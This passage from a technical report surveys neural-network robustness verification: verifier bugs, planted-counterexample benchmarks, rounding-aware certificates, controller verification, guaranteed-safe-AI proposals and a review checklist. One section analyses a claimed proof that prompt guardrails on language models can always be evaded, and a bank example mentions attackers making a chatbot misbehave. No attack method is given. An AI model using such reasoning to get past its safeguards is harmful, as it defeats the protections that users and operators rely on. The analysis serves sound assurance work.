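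Under this rule, the 2026 error counts were 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and such a bug does not produce false certificates.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

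If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition's organizers cannot tell whether the proof is right. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in the vision-transformer benchmark, but its results later turned out to be unsound. The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem because its proposer generated logical formulas with known answers, half solvable and half not.

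In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) plant counterexamples in classifiers by training each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks elsewhere in the surrounding balls. They keep only the counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find, so that a verifier has to attempt a proof instead of stopping at an easy refutation. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and any "proved" answer for one of these cases is false.

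The benchmark exposed false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. It assumed that the stride of an average-pooling layer equals the width of its window. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Before its developers fixed the bug, agreement between the two verifiers on such a network would have been poor evidence that either was right. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

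These networks have between 10 and 75 inputs, few enough for many verifiers to handle. A verifier that passes the benchmark may still have bugs in how it handles layer types that the benchmark does not include.

### Proving the certifier correct

Testing cannot show that a certifier is free of bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) therefore presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program computes Lipschitz bounds for a globally-robust network and uses them to certify individual outputs. Dafny checks a proof that the program certifies an output only if every input within the radius gets the same predicted class. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

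While developing it, they found three flaws in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released for such networks:

- A bug produced Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with small weights. On one MNIST network, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
- The code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius.
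- Rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with tiny weights into zero, which made every radius look safe.

The design also had a weakness in how it estimated the amount each layer can stretch a vector. Its method approached the true value from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the true value from above.

Their guarantee still assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. The proof about the certifier is correct, but the deployed network does not meet this assumption, and the verified certifier would issue all of Murray's false certificates described above. Users also have to trust Dafny's proof checker and the compiler that turns the program into executable code.

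### Lipschitz certificates that allow for rounding

Murray went on to remove the assumption of exact arithmetic. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because a rounded network has no such constant: its output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant $L$ of the exact network's margin and bounds the rounding separately. Let $\hat m$ be the margin that the program computes, let $E_x$ limit its error at the certified input $x$, and let $E_B$ limit its error anywhere in the ball. Then for every $x'$ in the ball,

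$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_B \;\ge\; m(x) - L\epsilon - E_B \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_x - L\epsilon - E_B.$$

The program cannot change its answer within the ball if $\hat m(x) > L\epsilon + E_x + E_B$. With more than two classes, the same check applies to each rival class.

The certifier finds the two error limits by working through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the incoming error by the layer's maximum magnification factor, then adds a limit on the rounding error the layer introduces. The limit for a sum of products holds for every order of addition, so the certificate does not depend on the order the program uses. The certifier also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format.

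In the two-input network, $E_x + E_B$ is below $10^{-6}$ in single precision. Subtracting $10^{-6}$ from the margin of 1.5 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ lowers the certified radius from 0.75 to 0.7499995, which rules out the false certificate described at the beginning of this section.

Most of the networks that Murray tested in single precision lose few certificates. The last column uses an additional double-precision run to tighten the error limits.

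| Dataset | Radius | Certified if arithmetic were exact | Certified with rounding covered | With the additional run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method loses points on CIFAR-10 because the rounding limits grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the certified radius. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 1.2 points. In half precision, the method certified nothing on any dataset.

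The certificate assumes standard rounding and a network of fully connected layers with ReLU or similarly simple activation functions. Some software, including TensorFlow's single-precision mode, replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to that behaviour only on paper. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the main theory, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program. Users must currently choose between a verified program that ignores rounding in the network and an unverified one that accounts for it.

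### Other ways to match the proof to the program

Rounding outward is more widely available. PyRAT's developers, for example, say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Jia and Rinard warn that such bounds depend on how the program performs its calculations, so a faster convolution method or a lower precision can invalidate them. They recommend specifying which implementations each verifier's results cover.

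They also suggest changing the network so that all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are larger than any rounding error, the program can remove the error by rounding each result to the correct multiple. The verifier and the program then compute the same function. The certificate covers only this quantised network, whose accuracy and robustness may differ from the original's.

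A more direct approach is to verify the program's source code under the computer's own arithmetic. The results in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) show that general-purpose software verifiers are far from doing this reliably. On 912 problems, without added models of mathematical library functions, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

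### Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a counterexample but not a bare answer of "proved", so some verifiers also output a proof. For the two-input network at radius 0.4, the proof could have two cases, split by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, with a derivation of $m \ge 0.7$ in each. A separate checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball and repeats the arithmetic. It does not need to search for a useful split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. If a bug in the search produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it.

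Zhou and colleagues note that each existing method of this kind works only with a particular verifier. The competition's organisers want to require proofs eventually, but did not in 2025 or 2026. Users must still trust the checker, and even a checked proof about real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, which computes with rounded numbers.

Checking a certificate normally requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince others that a calculation on hidden weights gave the stated result. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) applies this technique to robustness certificates. Zero-knowledge proof systems represent fractions with whole numbers from a finite set, which loses more precision than ordinary floating point.

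*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier zero-knowledge protocols overlooked rounding errors and could therefore certify false properties. Its system computes interval bounds that account for these errors in both fully connected and convolutional networks. It produces fairness certificates up to a hundred times faster than the previous best protocol. But a zero-knowledge certificate applies to the weights the owner committed to. Users still need evidence that the network they query uses the same weights and runs on a machine whose arithmetic the bounds cover.

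*TAO* addresses part of that problem by checking whether a remote machine ran the agreed network. Machines that run the same network correctly can still produce slightly different results, so it accepts results within a tolerance for each operation. If the margin on some input is smaller than the accumulated tolerance, two runs that pass the check can predict different classes.

### A checklist for someone handed a certificate

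1. Does the deployed file contain exactly the certified weights? Compare cryptographic hashes. Pruning, quantising or retraining the network after certification produces a different network that needs its own certificate.
2. Do inputs reach the network on the scale that the specification uses? A radius of 0.1 on pixels between 0 and 1 is a different guarantee if the program rescales the pixels first.
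3. Which arithmetic does the certificate cover? Ask about the precision, the rounding rules and the order of addition. If the answer is "real numbers", ask for the certified lower bound on the margin and compare it with the differences between the deployed program's scores and those of a double-precision run. A large gap is reassuring for an ordinarily trained network, but it is not a proof.
4. Who chose the weights? If that person might gain from a false certificate, accept only one that covers the deployed program's rounding.
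5. Which settings could change later? Record the processor, library version and batch size, and repeat the check after an update to any of them.
6. Which version of the verifier produced the result, and has anyone tested it on known answers with the same types of layer? If a second verifier agrees, find out whether the two share a library.
7. Is there a proof that a separate checker can read, or a proof about the certifier's code? Ask what each one assumes about the network's arithmetic.
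8. If the guarantee is a failure rate estimated from samples, did the samples run through the deployed program with its normal settings? If so, the estimate already includes the effects of rounding.

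## Why such guarantees are rare in practice

Most organisations that deploy a neural network never receive a certificate. Their models are usually far larger than verifiers can handle, and verifiers can seldom prove the properties that users need. Regulators have also been willing to accept other evidence.

### The size gap

The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe used networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. Language models with public weights reached about a trillion parameters in July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2. The leading American laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models.

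| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | Lyapunov conditions in a region |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | rules about the advice given |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | stable class at radius 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | stable class, sometimes for one changed pixel |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | a prompt of many thousand tokens | no comparable benchmark |

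Kimi K2 is more than 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16 and about 13 million times the size of the transformers, which are the closest to it in design. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of those transformers also simplified them, using only two or three layers with three attention heads and replacing the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound. These transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For the competition's object detector, its proposers replaced most of a standard design with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images as input.

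A language model also runs once for every token it writes, and each token affects the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible answers of 500 tokens. A proof about whole answers has to account for all of them, so the gap is wider than it appears from the parameter counts.

Size is less of an obstacle for some guarantees, however. The LipNeXt image classifiers have up to two billion parameters and can be certified because of how they are built. Smoothing and sampling can also handle large models, since they only require running them. Size mainly prevents proofs about networks already trained for another purpose, and retraining them for certification usually lowers accuracy.

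### Properties that can be written down

Even a verifier that worked on every network would need a specification. The usual one limits how much each pixel can change, and it is popular because it is easy to write down. But drivers need a car to read every road sign correctly, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a given sign. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a sign on which someone has altered the digit 3 and an unusual but genuine sign from Alaska, neither of which can be produced by slightly changing each pixel of a clean photograph.

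Attempts to certify more realistic changes often cover only tiny ranges. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after the camera moves. One of its ranges is $10^{-5}$ metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre, and another is a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, both smaller than the camera movements of any real robot. The verifier also receives only the highest and lowest value each pixel takes during the movement, so it has to cover many images that no camera position produces.

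Proofs about language classifiers have another gap. In the safeNLP benchmark, which the competition also used, one classifier has to recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another has to recognise medical queries. A language model converts one sentence's known rewordings into points in a numerical space, and each proof covers only the box around those points. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model.

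One way to describe realistic images is to generate them with a second network. In a benchmark based on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the scene. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, few enough that a verifier can split the input space into boxes. The verifier can then prove a property for every image the generator produces in a given range of positions. Testing is still needed to check whether real camera images resemble the generated ones.

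A failure rate can be certified without checking every image, but only for a specified input distribution. Real inputs rarely follow a known formula, and they change after deployment.

### Aviation, standards and neural controllers

Aviation is a natural place to look for formal guarantees because manufacturers already have to justify safety-critical software to a regulator. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed three networks to the verification competition. Each uses sensor readings taken over time to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

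Collins proposed three kinds of property. The first, robustness, requires the estimate to change little when a few readings change. Between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, so at least 96% of the inputs stay fixed. The second requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift in a way that indicates more or less wear. The third requires the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. All three are more useful than properties about pixel changes, because an engineer can say why each should hold, but the first two still apply only around chosen test inputs.

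In 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report that used an estimator of this kind to study how proofs could support an application for approval. The study was not part of an application, so its proofs did not lead to the approval of any product. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is stable, so an applicant can offer other evidence instead.

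The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods, including which properties to state and how to check them over a system's life. It sets no radius that every network must reach, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but it does not require a proof.

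Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for a guarantee. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it only for safety-critical and security-critical uses, and suggest diagnostic methods that need less computation elsewhere.

Research on neural controllers comes closer to the properties people want, because it verifies what the controlled machine does. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. A tool starts with a box of possible states and bounds the controller's output over that box. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach by the controller's next decision, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the whole period. The bounds are slightly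 loose at each step, so the sets can grow until the proof fails.

In the cruise-control problem, the network has five layers of 20 neurons, or about 1,800 parameters. The car in front is 79 to 100 metres ahead and starts to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The tool has to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the car behind covers in 1.4 seconds. At the starting speed, the required gap is about 52 metres.

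This scenario is easy. Under the benchmark's equations, a controller that always commanded zero acceleration would also pass, because the gap would shrink only from 79 metres to about 67. The proof rules out a network that speeds up at the wrong moment, but it doesn't show that the network can handle an emergency.

In another problem, the four state variables of a cart on a spring must all stay between $-2$ and 2 for 20 seconds. The proof covers only a single box of starting states with sides of 0.1, and it would take $40^4$, or 2.56 million, such boxes to fill the permitted region.

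The aircraft problem, VerticalCAS, uses nine networks of about 1,950 parameters each to tell a pilot whether to climb or descend. The pilot has some freedom in how to respond. After "clear of conflict", for example, the pilot may choose any of three accelerations each second, which gives 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds. The aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Passengers care about this separation, whereas the ACAS Xu benchmark only checks single pieces of advice.

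These results come from research tools applied to research controllers, and success in the competition does not amount to approval. The tools also do not all analyse the same system. One of them, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, although the benchmarks specify decisions at fixed intervals.

### Why software proofs became cheap and network proofs did not

Ordinary software also lacked proofs for decades, mainly because people had to write them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort for two landmark projects at about three person-years for CompCert, a compiler, and 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system.

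AI has now removed much of that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents joint work with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program started from any of 239 test entry points exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

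The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements about all inputs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

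Nothing similar is available for a trained network. "Does not crash" is a meaningful and useful requirement for every input to a program, but a network nearly always returns its scores without crashing, whether they are right or wrong. A labelled test image cannot be turned into a requirement on all images either, because its label is the correct answer for that image only. Someone would have to define the correct answer for every image, which is the problem that led people to train a network.

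Proof length is another difficulty. Programmers usually have a reason why each part of their code works, and a proof can follow that reasoning. A network's code is a few simple loops, and its behaviour depends on weights that may have no short explanation. Gross and colleagues met this problem in their work on compact proofs, where errors that cancelled in the network added up in the proof. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both these proofs and the software proofs, so a lack of expertise in formal methods does not explain the difference in results.

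Some true robustness properties also probably have no short proof. Finding a counterexample to a robustness property is NP-complete, as explained earlier. If every true robustness property had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. A better proof writer can find short proofs faster only when they exist.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see a related shift in software in *The proof is in the spec*, where the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain from that conclusion, but experience with neural networks supports it.

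Proofs that are easy to produce can still help with the software around a network. Verifiers are ordinary programs, so a proof could rule out errors such as a false certificate caused by a bug in a shared library. Murray's certifier for rounded arithmetic is an obvious candidate, because its theory has a machine-checked proof but its code does not. AI could also write the compact proofs that researchers now write by hand, once someone has an accurate enough explanation of the network.

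### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more capable systems on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

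The cruise-control problem already has all three parts. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is the minimum gap, and its verifier is one of the four tools. The dispute is over whether the same approach can work for problems where nobody has such equations.

Under the programme, an AI system could propose a plan, a program or a small controller, and the verifier could check the proposal before anyone uses it. This avoids the size gap, because the verifier does not have to prove anything about a trillion weights, but it still requires a specification and a world model.

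In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols and that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) replies that a model can be useful even if it covers only a limited domain, and that it can include its own uncertainty.

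A proof can allow for errors in a model's equations by covering a range of disturbances. One benchmark in the competition for neural controllers adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 to a vehicle's acceleration, and the proof has to hold for every disturbance of that size. A user who is less sure of the equations can allow a larger disturbance, but each increase enlarges the set of reachable states, and with enough uncertainty the proof fails or the property becomes false. Engineers can measure whether the allowance is large enough for a vehicle, but for a system that advises millions of people, nobody knows which variables the model should contain. The approach therefore works for physical systems with well-understood mechanics, but it has yet to be demonstrated for the harms that motivate the programme.

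Other critics argue that proof is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether the behaviour of every program has a given non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones, such as the software libraries that Claude verified. The paper also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that the limit holds on finite hardware, but that theorem concerns statements about finite structures of every size at once. A single machine with fixed memory has finitely many states, so checking it is possible in principle, though usually not in practice.

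*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, because AI by definition works where nobody can enumerate the cases. The cruise controller is a counterexample if it counts as AI. Its states are continuous, so nobody can list them, but a finite number of boxes can cover them. The paper's practical suggestion, to limit a system's capability to what people can verify, is compatible with the programme it criticises.

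The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a milder limit. A gatekeeper that refuses some safe programs is incomplete, but it can still be sound. Supporters of guaranteed safety can accept this incompleteness if the gatekeeper approves enough programs to be useful.

### What the NIST result shows

In June 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced a proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a language model from producing forbidden content. According to the announcement, some prompt will always get past them.

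Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument has four steps:

1. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
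2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, so the statement is true for some $x$.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
4. The search program only needs to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs $x$. This contradicts the statement, so the checker can never confirm it.

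The argument shows that some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof the checker would accept. But those statements concern how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. The search in step 3 also assumes a way to list the forbidden prompts, which is the task guardrails are supposed to fail at.

The conclusion about evasion therefore does not follow. A filter that blocks every prompt satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and no prompt gets past it. The theorem lacks a requirement that the system remain helpful, which a valid impossibility result would need in order to exclude this useless filter.

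Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of permitted and forbidden ones exists in principle, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to go through every prompt.

The result does not show how often guardrails fail or how much searching an attack requires, and it does not provide a method of attack. It also does not affect the certificates in this report, because a proof about a perturbation ball or a bound on a failure rate does not depend on confirming statements about compression.

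NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and planning to limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice is sound, but the long record of broken defences supports it better than the theorem does.

### A cruise controller and a bank's chatbot

Suppose a carmaker wants to use the cruise controller described above. It is possible to prove a guarantee about the car's motion, but the competition's scenario is too easy. If the car in front braked at 8 metres per second squared, as in an emergency stop, a controller that did nothing would let the gap fall to about 7 metres. The specification should therefore cover all braking up to that rate and a wide range of speeds and gaps.

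The amount of computation is manageable. With boxes as large as the competition's, covering speeds up to 40 metres per second for both cars takes 40,000 combinations of speed ranges. Dividing the gap between the cars into ten ranges brings the total to 400,000. If each proof took ten seconds, the whole set would take 46 days on one computer, or one day on 46 computers. Allowing for different initial accelerations would multiply the number of proofs, and any box whose proof failed would need further splitting.

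A proof that the car is safe for five seconds also doesn't cover the sixth. The carmaker could instead look for a set of safe states that the car cannot leave. If every state in the set leads to one in the set by the next decision, the car stays safe for as long as the equations hold. The competition's cersyve benchmark requires proofs of this kind.

Testing then has to cover what the proof assumes. This includes errors in the measured gap, worn brakes, wet or sloping roads, vehicles that cut in, and the rounding in the car's own computer. If the proof is correct, the car can violate the specification only when an assumption fails, so

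$$P(\text{unsafe gap}) \le P(\text{some assumption fails}).$$

If the carmaker records 30,000 independent journeys and no assumption fails on any of them, it can claim with 95% confidence that an assumption fails on fewer than about one journey in 10,000. More dangerous conditions need separate tests, because ordinary journeys may contain very few of them.

Suppose a bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions and look up their accounts. No available method can prove that the model's advice is always correct, and nobody could fully specify what correct advice is. But the bank can bound how often the advice is wrong over a stated distribution of conversations. If staff check 3,000 fresh conversations from that distribution and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Checking them takes 50 hours at one minute each. Showing that the rate is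 below one in a million would take 3 million error-free conversations, or about 25 years of one person's working time.

Neither figure applies to customers who try to make the model misbehave. To guard against them, the bank needs testers who attack the system before and after launch, but even if the testers find no flaw, the bank has no bound on the risk.

The bank can, however, prove that the model will not reveal other customers' records if an ordinary program fetches the records and returns only those of the customer who has logged in. The proof is about that program, so it holds whatever anyone types, provided that the login is genuine and the model has no other source of customer data. Vassilev says the result concerns systems that contain the information they are supposed to protect, whereas here the model never receives other customers' records. The bank can similarly limit payments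 with a program that requires the customer to confirm each transfer outside the chat. The bank must still test for bad advice, misleading summaries of the customer's own account, and attempts to persuade the customer to confirm a transfer they should refuse.
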